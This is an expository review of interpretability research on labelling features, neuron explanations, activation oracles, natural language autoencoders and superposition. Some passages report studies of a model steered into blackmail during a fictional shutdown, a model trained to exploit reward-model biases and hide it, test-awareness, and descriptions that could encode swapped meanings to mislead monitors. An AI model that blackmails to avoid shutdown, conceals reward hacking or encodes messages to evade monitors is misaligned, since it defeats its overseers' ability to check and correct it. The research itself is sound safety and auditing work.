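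The difference showed up in the later features that each one feeds. To test whether this holds more widely, Goel and colleagues assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which affected the model's answer to a given prompt. They asked a language model to rank the features in each group by how likely each was to be that one. A score of 0 means it always put the right feature first, and random ranking scores 0.5 on average. Given only the usual example texts, it scored 0.457, barely better than chance. Adding the later features and the most strongly promoted words improved the score to 0.355. The test was small and the gain modest, but the poor first result is worrying because so many published labels are based on example texts alone.

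The same problem affects safety research. Goel and colleagues found several features related to desperation and strengthened each in turn while Claude Haiku 4.5 faced a fictional shutdown that it could prevent by blackmail. The model normally refuses. Only one of the features made it blackmail someone, and that feature was the only one connected to later features for acting on desperation instead of describing it.

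Labelling features is error-prone even for arithmetic, where researchers can test a feature on every possible input. Ameisen and colleagues first labelled one feature "the sum ends in 5" from its example texts. When they tested it on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, they found that it responded to additions of a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9. Most of the 30 million features in Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder have no such complete test, and there are far too many for people to label by hand.

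## Networks trained to describe another network in words

Researchers have 30 million features to label, so a network that writes the labels would be useful. In 2017, Mark Riedl's group tried something similar by training a network to explain a game-playing program's moves in ordinary English. Listeners liked the explanations, although they were not based on the program's actual reasons.

### The Frogger system

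In *Rationalization*, Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017) asked 12 people to think aloud while playing Frogger, an arcade game in which the player moves a frog past cars and across floating logs. The players then matched their remarks to particular moves, producing 225 pairs of a move and a spoken reason.

This was too little text to train a network and check its answers, so the researchers turned the remarks into a grammar, a set of rules that generates similar sentences for each kind of situation. They used the grammar to choose a sentence for each move, based on the move and the state of the game before and after it. They then trained a translation network to produce the sentence from the same information. On moves held back from training, the network produced the right kind of sentence 69 to 80 per cent of the time, depending on the map. Always choosing the most common kind would have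 been right 17 to 20 per cent of the time.

In a second experiment, 53 adults watched videos of three robots that made the same moves. One robot gave the network's reasons, one only announced each move, and one displayed numbers. The robot that gave reasons got the highest satisfaction ratings, and one participant wrote that it "felt like a friend rather than a robot".

The program that played the game had learned to choose moves with a high expected score, but the translation network was not given those scores. The network would have produced the same human reasons for a different program that made the same moves on another basis. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that the sentences need not reflect the real decision process, and pointed out that people also invent plausible reasons for what they do. A follow-up, *Automated Rationale Generation* (2019), tried giving the network only the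 part of the board that the program used, but it still measured how people perceived the explanations.

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the behaviour. To measure it, researchers have to compare the explanation with something inside the program, since neither satisfaction nor agreement with the grammar measures faithfulness.

### GPT-4 on the neurons of GPT-2

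In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* presented GPT-4's descriptions of all 307,200 neurons in a version of GPT-2, a much smaller model. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* summarises the method in three steps.

1. GPT-4 reads passages marked with the neuron's activations and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to.
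2. GPT-4 uses the description to predict the neuron's activations.
3. A program scores the description by how well the predicted activations match the real ones.

Unlike the Frogger sentences, these descriptions could be tested against the network. Most failed, but over 1,000 scored at least 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

Even a high score could be misleading. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, explain that the score was a correlation over only ten passages, five that activated the neuron strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "2000 and 2001". The mistake can affect the score only if "2001" appears in one of the five random passages. If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance of this is about 0.5 per cent (1 − 0.999⁵), so the wrong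 description would almost always get a perfect score.

Huang and colleagues took 300 of the descriptions that scored at least 0.8 and wrote test sentences to check whether each neuron responded to everything its description covered and to nothing else. On average, the neurons responded to 64 per cent of the examples that fitted their descriptions, and the descriptions covered only half of what the neurons responded to. One neuron described as responding to days of the week did not respond to "Thursday". The original scores had almost no correlation with the new ones (−0.1).

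They also used activation patching to test whether the neurons had the effects their descriptions implied. A neuron that represents years, for example, should affect how GPT-2 completes "The year after 2000 is". They found no evidence of such effects. Describing single neurons may be part of the problem, because a polysemantic neuron has no short and accurate description.

### Activation Oracles

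Later inspectors read whole activations. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about the activations of another model, called the target. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, built theirs from a copy of the target. The oracle's prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, such as "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" Early in the oracle's run, a program adds one of the target's activations, v, to the oracle's own activation, h, at each placeholder:

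h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

The formula keeps the direction of v but gives it the length of h. For example, if h is (3, 4), which has length 5, and v is (0, 2), the program adds (0, 5) to h, and h′ is (3, 9). Adding a vector in this way is steering, used here to pass information to the oracle.

The oracle learned from about a million examples of three kinds:

- questions about the target's hidden instructions, such as what tone the assistant is using after an instruction to talk like a pirate
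- yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a film review is positive
- predicting up to 20 tokens that came before or after the recorded activations.

An oracle could do well on all these by recovering the words the target had read, so Karvonen and colleagues also tested it on information that was in the target's weights but not in the prompt. In one test, 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. When models had learned facts about invented people, the oracle got about 14 per cent of the facts right on open models and 35 per cent on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

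Most of these answers were wrong, and the oracle's wrong answers look just like its right ones because it was never trained to express doubt. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, looked for a usable measure of confidence. They tested four oracles on the secret-word task, with 6,000 samples for each method and oracle. The oracles were right 17 to 65 per cent of the time.

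Asking the oracle to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 gave no useful signal. One oracle reported 100 for the correct answer "blue" and 100 for an incorrect answer about the same model. Asking the original question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer came up worked much better. This gave 75 per cent for the correct answer and 10 per cent for the incorrect one. The best method was to score each of the 20 possible words directly, which more than doubled accuracy in one case, but it requires a list of candidates, which an investigator who doesn't know what a model is hiding often won't have.

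### Natural language autoencoders

Training an oracle also requires questions with known answers, which limits the training to things researchers can already check. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues removed this requirement in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Their natural language autoencoder, or NLA, is based on the sparse autoencoder but replaces its list of features with English text. It consists of two networks that start as copies of the target.

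The activation verbalizer, AV, receives an activation h in a fixed prompt, in the place where a word's embedding would normally go, and writes a description z of four or five short passages. The activation reconstructor, AR, reads only the description and outputs an estimate of h. Training minimises

loss = E‖h − AR(z)‖², where z is a description that AV writes for h

E is the average over many activations and descriptions. The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

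FVE = 1 − loss / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. A reconstructor that always outputs h̄ scores 0, and a perfect one scores 1. If always outputting h̄ gives an error of 1 and the reconstructor's error is 0.3, the FVE is 0.7.

This loss would be just as low if the verbalizer wrote gibberish that the reconstructor could decode. In early experiments the text sometimes degenerated while the FVE rose, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added a warm start. They gave snippets of text to Claude Opus 4.5 and asked it what a language model reading each snippet must be "thinking about". The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the FVE to about 0.3–0.4.

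The main training used reinforcement learning, in which a network produces different outputs and shifts towards those that receive more reward. For each activation h, the verbalizer writes several descriptions and receives more reward for those that bring the reconstructor closer to h. The reconstructor keeps learning from the same descriptions, and a penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting far from its warm-start style. The FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

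The researchers looked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so most of the information seems to lie in the ordinary meaning of the text. They still think enough further training would probably produce a code.

### The rabbit and the mouse

One case study follows up on an earlier finding from attribution graphs that Claude 3.5 Haiku picks a rhyme before it starts a line. Given the opening of a couplet about someone who saw a carrot and had to grab it, Claude Opus 4.6 continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The NLA's description of the line break, before any of the second line existed, predicted a joke ending in "rabbit". It also quoted a sentence about wearing a white jacket, which does not appear in the prompt.

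To test whether the planned rhyme was real, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", ran both versions through the reconstructor, and subtracted one result from the other:

Δ = AR(edited description) − AR(original description)

They then steered Opus 4.6 by adding a scaled copy of Δ to its activation at the line break. When the scale was large enough, "rabbit" no longer appeared at the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering worked only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one that ended with a mouse in the house of a cat. Replacing the activation with one reconstructed from the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it consistently produced "mouse" on Claude 3.5 Haiku, with an NLA trained at the layer where the earlier study had located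 the plan.

Because the edited text contained the word "mouse", steering with it may simply have made that word more likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran another experiment that avoids this problem. The instructions promised Opus 4.6 a reward for even numbers, the user asked for an odd number, and the model almost always gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference between the two versions, the model gave odd numbers more often. They take this as evidence that the description captures what the model believes.

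Šekrst and Geld (2026) offer a weaker reading in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The added vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as if its prompt had said that even numbers are penalised. On this reading, the activation affects the choice of number, but it could represent a belief, an instruction or just a tendency towards certain outputs. The weaker reading seems right, since steering would have the same effect in all three cases. The behaviour is also fragile, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

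### Auditing a model with a hidden motive

A harder test is whether NLAs help an investigator who doesn't know what to look for. The test used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku whose developers had deliberately given it a bad motive. Its training texts included invented research on 52 biases of reward models, the networks that score a model's answers during training. According to this research, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, for example. Further training taught the Haiku model to exploit 47 of the biases and conceal that it was doing so.

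The auditor was an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could talk to the target and use tools. An audit counted as a success if its report established that the target had learned about the biases as a documented phenomenon. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that auditors with an NLA succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time without access to the target's training data, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors without an NLA.

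The paper's other comparisons had mixed results. NLAs also helped auditors who could search all the training data, but not those who could search only the texts from the first stage of training, because those auditors could find the invented research almost at once by searching for "reward model". Sparse autoencoders brought no reliable improvement in any version. The NLA helped auditors connect an odd behaviour to its cause, but it did not help them find significantly more odd behaviours. An NLA trained on a layer just before the middle of the model produced terms related to reward models, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through did not.

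The verbalizer began as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights already contained the knowledge the auditor was looking for. The NLA may have drawn on those weights as well as on the activation. This makes little difference to an auditor, since both came from the same model, but it is a serious problem for someone who wants to know what the activation contained.

### Confabulation

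The sentence about the white jacket is a confabulation, a plausible statement in a machine-written explanation that its source does not support. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found many of these. Statements about the theme of a text were right more often than statements about details, and statements that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same with further training. A decline had seemed likely because deleting a true statement harmed the reconstruction more, on average, than deleting a false one.

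In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (September 2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues reported worse results. They tested four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and three that they trained themselves by the same recipe. They used a language model to split the descriptions into single claims and compare each claim with the text the target had read. The table gives the percentage of claims that the text contradicted or did not support. Its last column shows the results for Flow-NLA, their proposed remedy.

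| Target model | Released NLA | Same recipe, retrained | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.3 | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 76.4 | – | – |
| Apertus 8B | – | 81.3 | 72.8 |

These figures compare the descriptions with the text, not with the model's processing. A statement about what the model expected to come next could be correct even if nothing in the text supports it. But many of the errors are clear. One source sentence gave the performer Jonn Hart's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the description called him Kristopher Ellis, among other names.

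The descriptions were still useful. A language model that saw only a description from one of the released NLAs correctly answered 79 to 86 per cent of classification questions about the source, and picked the true continuation out of ten more than 96 per cent of the time. The Jonn Hart description suggests how a description can be partly invented and still useful. A reader can learn from an invented name that the passage is giving someone's real name, and this may be most of what the reconstructor needs.

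Lek and colleagues found that confabulation got worse as reconstruction got better. In their three training runs, the FVE correlated at 0.78 to 0.96 with an index that combines unsupported claims and writing faults. Michael Zhang and Alex Turner found something similar in *How robust are natural language autoencoders*. They gave an NLA a warm start on entirely implausible statements, and it reached nearly the same reconstruction accuracy as an ordinary NLA, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible.

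### Four directions

Reconstruction can also fail to reward a true, informative description. Lek and colleagues illustrate this with an activation that is equally likely to point right (1, 0), left (−1, 0), up (0, 1) or down (0, −1). The reconstructor must output a vector of length 1. The table shows the lowest average squared error it can achieve for each description. We added "right" and "right or up" for comparison.

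| Description | Directions still possible | Lowest average error |
|---|---|---|
| none | all four | 2 |
| "right" | right | 0 |
| "right or up" | right, up | 0.59 |
| "left or right" | left, right | 2 |

"Right or up" and "left or right" each rule out half of the possible directions. With "right or up", the reconstructor can improve on a guess made with no description by choosing a point between the two remaining directions. With "left or right", the average of the remaining directions is (0, 0), so no answer does better than that guess, and the verbalizer gets no reward for the description even though it is true.

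Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor both the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and the reconstructor has to remove the noise. Suppose the true activation points right, but the noise has moved it to a place equally close to right and up. Without a description, the best guess lies between the two. The description "left or right" rules out up, so the guess moves towards the true activation and the verbalizer receives a reward. Training repeats this at many noise levels, from almost no noise to almost pure noise.

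On all three models, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as useful as the standard ones and contained fewer unsupported claims, though well over half of their claims still lacked support. The four-direction example explains why the standard reward misses some true information, but not why false statements become more common. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that the new reward may still favour unsupported wording.

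Another remedy is to make the output easier to check. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) train a network to rebuild the target model's input text, then have a separate model answer questions from the rebuilt text alone. Anyone can compare the rebuilt text with the original. The method recovered more of the gist and detail of short passages than Activation Oracles did. But it recovers only the model's input, which investigators usually know already.

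### Picking out an activation without describing it truly

Šekrst and Geld argue that successful reconstruction shows only that a description contains enough information to identify the activation. A library's shelf mark identifies a book in the same way without describing its contents. A false description can also identify an activation. Suppose the verbalizer in the four-direction example always writes "left" for right and "right" for left, and the reconstructor has learned the same swap. Every reconstruction would then be perfect even though half of the descriptions are false.

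In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) proves a general version of this. The proof draws on emergent communication, the study of how agents that must cooperate develop a shared language. If the two networks consistently swap the meanings of words, reconstruction scores don't change, but a person who reads the words in their normal sense is misled. Even a perfect reconstruction score therefore doesn't guarantee that a reader will learn the truth.

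Denamganaï then tested released NLAs for two open models on about 95 conversations each. For every conversation, a language model wrote a true account and several false ones that differed in one or two claims, such as changing "trademark" to "copyright". A language model judge had to rank the true account first. A gain of 0 per cent means the evidence helped no more than evidence from the wrong conversation, and 100 per cent means perfect ranking.

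The judge gained 12 per cent on Qwen2.5 7B and about 25 per cent on Gemma 3 12B when given the NLA's description as evidence, compared with 92 to 100 per cent when given the transcript of the conversation. Methods that used the Qwen descriptions or activations could match accounts to conversations, with gains of 58 to 74 per cent. The descriptions identified the conversation fairly well but gave little evidence of which account of it was true. Replacing the description with an Activation Oracle's answer gave a gain of 19 per cent.

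This seems to conflict with a result from Lek and colleagues, who tested pairs of similar sentences such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Early in training, a judge already gave the right answer 3 to 11 times as much probability when it saw their NLAs' description of the correct sentence as when it saw the description of the other sentence. But this ratio also rises if the other description becomes more misleading, so it can improve even if the correct description doesn't become much more informative. The two studies also used different tasks, and both results may be right.

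In a second test, some multiple-choice questions came with a hint. The transcript couldn't show whether the hint had caused the model's answer, so Denamganaï ran the model again without it to find out. A linear probe could detect from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer. The NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them could infer little about its effect. This result is more worrying for monitoring than the first, because the main reason to read activations is to find influences that a transcript can't reveal.

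### If one black box explains another

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call their verbalizer a black box. A sceptic can reply that they have used one network nobody understands to explain another. If the verbalizer needs a third network to explain it, and the third needs a fourth, the explanations never end, and it is unclear what anyone has understood. Šekrst and Geld compare the situation to the Mechanical Turk, an eighteenth-century chess machine with a human player hidden inside. Its owner opened the doors to show audiences the gears, and they came away believing they had seen how it worked.

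People can check a description without understanding the network that wrote it, just as courts check testimony without understanding how a witness's brain works. NLAs have passed at least one check of this kind. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers suspected that someone had translated training prompts into English but left the answers in the original language, and they found such examples in the data, which are real whether or not the verbalizer was guessing.

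The reply works only when the check doesn't depend on the description or the network that wrote it. Reconstruction fails this condition because the reconstructor was trained on the output of the verbalizer it is supposed to check. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore compares the reconstructor's score with that of an independent reconstructor, and judges each claim separately. Changing the target network and watching its behaviour is a better check, but researchers have to design each experiment. An NLA writes about 500 tokens for every activation, far more than anyone could test this way.

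Some claims have no independent check. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested on 26 per cent of the problems in a well-known coding test, and in less than 1 per cent of real conversations. When the researchers made prompts more realistic, or steered the model towards or away from awareness of being tested, the figures generally changed as expected. Šekrst and Geld point out that the figures would also have changed if the activations had represented only how artificial a prompt looked. The experiments support the claim that something in the model tracks the difference between tests and normal use, but not that the model believes it is being tested.

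If a description doesn't mention something, a reader can't conclude that it is absent from the model. In a test where the model could use blackmail, it sometimes wrote that it suspected a test, but the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention this. Descriptions that reveal nothing concerning are therefore weak evidence that a model isn't hiding anything.

Even a description that passed every check would answer only part of the sceptic's question, because it would cover only what an activation represents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs currently give no insight into the algorithms a model uses.

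## Whether networks contain natural units, as tissue contains cells

To describe the algorithm a model uses, researchers first have to decide what its parts are. For tissue, biologists have settled on cells. They could also divide a leaf into square millimetres, but only cells help them explain how the leaf grows. A natural unit in this sense recurs, so a finding about one example carries over to others. It also has a role that people can describe and that helps them predict what the whole will do. A natural unit can have a few exceptions. For example, a skeletal muscle fibre forms when many cells fuse, but biologists still treat the cell as a unit of tissue.

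In a network, the candidates are neurons, directions and the features that sparse autoencoders learn. Neurons have the clearest boundaries, because the network applies its non-linear function to each one separately. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) gives this as a reason to expect single neurons to mean something on their own. It also means we can't rotate a layer's axes without changing what the network computes. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0).

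The residual stream is the running list of numbers that a language model's layers read and add to. Someone could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weights that write to it and read from it, and get the same outputs. Its individual numbers are therefore no more natural than any other directions, and a researcher needs a further reason to pick one direction out. A sparse autoencoder provides one, because a short sum of the directions it finds reproduces the activation, but those directions depend on how people set up the training.

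A neuron has a clear boundary, but so does a square millimetre of leaf. To count as a natural unit, a neuron must also pass the tests of recurrence, role and prediction.

### How to establish a unit: curve detectors

*Zoom In* contains the best worked example. Curve detectors are neurons in an early layer of the image network InceptionV1 that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different angle. Most researchers accepted that networks detect edges, but many doubted that they detect ears or faces. Some suspected that networks respond mainly to texture and that people had misread the neurons that seemed meaningful. Curves fall between these cases, and Olah and colleagues offered seven arguments that these neurons detect curves.

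1. When a program alters an image to excite the neuron as much as possible, it draws curves. Everything in the picture is there because it raised the activation, so curves do cause the response.
2. The photographs that excite the neuron most contain curves at the expected angle. Those that excite it moderately contain imperfect curves or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Drawn curves with varied angles, curvatures and backgrounds excite the neuron only near its preferred angle. Straight lines and sharp corners have little effect.
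4. If someone slowly rotates a photograph that excites one detector, that detector falls silent and the one for the next angle takes over. Together the detectors cover all 360 degrees.
5. The incoming weights spell out a method for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that use the detectors are ones that should need curves, such as those for circles, spirals and curved surfaces.
7. Researchers who set all the weights by hand, following their understanding of the method, got artificial detectors that behave much like the learned ones.

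The argument from weights is the most unusual, since nobody can read the wiring of a brain in such detail. Each curve detector takes input from simpler ones in the previous layer, through a 5 by 5 grid of weights. For a simpler detector with a similar angle, the positive weights in the grid lie along an arc, so the later neuron adds up evidence for short pieces of curve along a longer one. For simpler detectors with the opposite angle, the weights along the arc are negative.

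The arguments make up for one another's weaknesses. Drawings can show a curve without the features that usually accompany it in photographs, such as a change of colour along an edge. But drawings cover only what the researchers thought to draw, while a large collection of photographs may include things they didn't think of. Even so, Olah and colleagues don't rule out that some rare second stimulus also activates the neurons, and they could not explain many of the smaller weights.

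They also applied these tests to an unexpected feature, high-low frequency detectors, which respond when one side of an image patch contains fine detail and the other only broad, smooth variation. The detectors' purpose puzzled the researchers until they realized that, in a photograph with a blurred background, the border between sharp and smooth areas is often the edge of an object.

Complex features are harder to test. To vary the angle of a dog's head, the researchers needed a three-dimensional model. The weights were still informative. Over three layers, InceptionV1 keeps separate pathways for left-facing and right-facing heads that suppress each other. The network then combines them into neurons that respond to a head facing either way. The researchers had thought a jumble of eyes, fur and snout would be easier for the network to detect.

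### Cats, cars and dogs

The same network supplied the standard evidence against neurons as units. Neuron 4e:55, in a late layer, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues considered whether these might share some subtle property and decided that they don't, because the images that excite the neuron most show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets in full detail. Such neurons make circuits much harder to read, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

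Olah and colleagues also described how such a neuron might arise. In a middle layer, one neuron detects cars by responding to windows above wheels. The next layer has no such neuron, and the car signal goes instead to several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Because the network already had a clean car detector, this mixing suggested that it served a purpose. Olah and colleagues called it superposition and proposed that the network saved neurons by using some of the same ones for both cars and dogs.

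For this to work, a later neuron has to get the car back out. Suppose a car raises three dog neurons by 1 each, while a dog of any one breed raises only one of them. A later neuron could add up the three and subtract 2:

car = ReLU(n₁ + n₂ + n₃ − 2)

A car gives 3 − 2 = 1. A single dog gives 1 − 2 = −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The scheme fails only on a picture with all three dog breeds, which is rare.

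Nick Cammarata found this circuit with Olah in 2019 and helped write *Zoom In*. He withdrew the interpretation in October 2026, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He writes that no later neuron uses the combination, so the network was building later features out of earlier ones in the ordinary way, not storing a car feature among the dog features. *Zoom In* showed only this one circuit of its kind, and Cammarata knows of no other published since.

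Cammarata has also changed his mind about the cat-and-car neuron. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, he now thinks it responds to a V shape found in both cats and cars. This contradicts the earlier reading, and the tests used on curve detectors could settle the matter. If he is right, a drawing of a bare V should activate the neuron, and a cat or car without a V should not. The V shape would also have to explain the neuron's response to cat legs.

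### The argument for going back to neurons

Cammarata's essay makes a wider claim, which he calls a working hypothesis, that networks in general are "already clean" and that researchers can study their neurons directly instead of first training a second network to untangle them. The best evidence for it comes from InceptionV1. When researchers first studied its last layer, they could interpret almost none of the neurons. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. He now finds 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in that layer easy to interpret.

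If a shortage of neurons had caused the mixing, the mixing should have remained, because the number of neurons stayed the same. Cammarata blames the old design, which he says made the late layers overflow, and weak tools that made the result look worse than it was. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the small versions covered broader categories rather than combining unrelated things, so a single neuron responded to every kind of car where a larger network had a separate neuron for each of several kinds.

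Cammarata explains most of the remaining cases by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes during training to detect things related to what it already detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might list two unrelated meanings. When he retrained InceptionV1 with its original design and followed the messiest neurons he could find, they too seemed to be expanding to related features.

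For language models he gives a figure for neuron poles. In many recent models a neuron multiplies two weighted sums of its input x, after passing one of them through a function called SiLU:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x), where SiLU(s) = s · σ(s)

The sum g · x acts as a gate. If it is 4, SiLU gives about 3.9, and if it is −4, SiLU gives only −0.07, which nearly shuts the neuron off. The neuron multiplies this value by a second sum to get its activation. When g · x is 4, a second sum of 2 gives an activation of about 7.9, and −2 gives about −7.9. The neuron's output is the activation times a fixed list of numbers, w, so it adds about 7.9w in the first case and subtracts it in the second. The positive and negative signs are the neuron's two poles, which can have different functions.

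From preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, an open model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 per cent have two related jobs, and he does not yet understand 2 to 4 per cent. In 2023, a project he had started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7 per cent of the neurons it studied, by its most generous measure. That year, Bricken and colleagues scored the interpretability of neurons in a one-layer model from 0 to 14, and the typical neuron scored 0. These studies used different models and standards, so the rise to 90 per cent does not measure progress.

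Cammarata warns against relying on the number, which he removed from a draft and then restored because early readers wanted one. It depends on how weak an activation must be for a researcher to ignore it. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The number also depends on what counts as one job, such as whether similar idioms in two languages are one thing or two. The tools can also report jobs that a neuron doesn't have. One tool reported unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron because it examined only the text before each token, while the neuron was often responding to the fact that "boat" came next.

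This latitude is a weakness, because a critic who counts weak activations and separates the two languages could report a much lower figure from the same neurons. We learn more from tests that don't require anyone to decide what counts as one thing.

### Predicting what neurons do

Cammarata's colleagues at Goodfire ran tests of that sort for *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 10 November 2026). They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. When they set the weakest 92.2 per cent of activations in the chosen experts to zero on every token, the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose by only 2.9 per cent. Most of a neuron's influence comes from its strongest 3 per cent of activations in each direction.

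Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and sorted these patterns into groups they call modes. Most neurons have a single mode or one that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. This approach tests whether a neuron does the same thing each time, rather than whether the texts that excite it look alike. They still accept that some neurons are polysemantic.

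Finally, AI agents experimented on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers put to three uses.

- A second model used a description to pick out passages that excite the neuron from random text. It was right 95 per cent of the time.
- Switching a neuron off damages the model's predictions. Putting back activations that a model had guessed from the description repaired 73 per cent of the repairable damage, at least where the neuron fires strongly.
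- Agents used the descriptions to write new text, and some of it excited the neurons more than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The 95 per cent figure is the weakest evidence among these results, because random text is an easy comparison. The description "American states" would separate passages about Colorado from random text nearly as well as the correct description. Gurnee and colleagues describe the same problem with probes. If a test set contains only politicians' names and random words, probing can't distinguish a neuron for politicians from one for people in general. The guessed activations are better evidence, since a vague description would lead to guesses of activity in the wrong places.

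### What a neuron writes

Two posts from Anthropic's fellowship programme on 23 November focus on what a neuron adds to the model rather than what excites it. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", although it looks polysemantic when judged by its inputs. A published automatic description of when the neuron fires does not include the name.

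Researchers used the Jacobian lens to translate neurons' outputs into words, and found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. This only partly answers the older complaint that neurons mix unrelated concepts, because the test would not detect a neuron that adds "John" on one prompt and something unrelated on another.

Shone and Dunlap tested two other objections. One is that models may represent a concept differently from layer to layer, which would make neurons hard to compare. But neurons' outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model when moved to other layers. The other is that models spread facts over many neurons. Shone and Dunlap confirmed this, as they usually had to change many neurons before a model got a fact wrong. But these neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact, so a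 person could still follow how the model recalled it.

The companion post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), tests neurons on practical safety work. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons by their descriptions, the examples that activated them most strongly, and their outputs, without further training or labels. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods. Comparing each neuron with its version from before further training also helped an auditor find hidden behaviour that the training had put into a model.

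The weaker detection is little evidence against neurons being natural units. A trained classifier can combine thousands of neurons in whatever proportions suit the task, and sparse autoencoder features also performed worse than simple probes. A classifier can distinguish sick from healthy tissue well without having any part that corresponds to a cell.

### The case for superposition

Removing the car circuit as an example of superposition still leaves other evidence for it. Elhage and colleagues had shown that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions when the features are rare, and nothing in the new work contradicts this. How much superposition occurs in full-sized models, and where, is still an open question.

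Gurnee and colleagues have the most direct evidence from real language models. They studied seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, by training probes to detect over 100 features using only k neurons at a time. A feature may have a dedicated neuron if a probe with k = 1 detects it well, and may be spread out if the probe needs several neurons. In the early layers, single neurons responded to many unrelated word sequences, and a combination of such neurons picked out "social security". These layers also had large weights and negative biases, as small networks do when they learn superposition. The middle layers had what looked like dedicated neurons, for instance for Python code.

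Cammarata's question about the car circuit also applies here. A probe can find a combination of neurons that the model never uses, so the "social security" result would be more convincing with proof that a later layer uses the combination. But a single percentage for a whole model could hide the pattern that Gurnee and colleagues found, with messy early layers and clean middle ones. Counting the clean neurons in each layer of the same model, by the same standard, would test both views.

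Much of the dispute may also come from conflating polysemanticity with superposition. The LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two. Polysemanticity is a property of single neurons, whereas superposition can also occur in the residual stream, which has no neurons. Making each neuron respond to a single feature would therefore not remove superposition from the residual stream.

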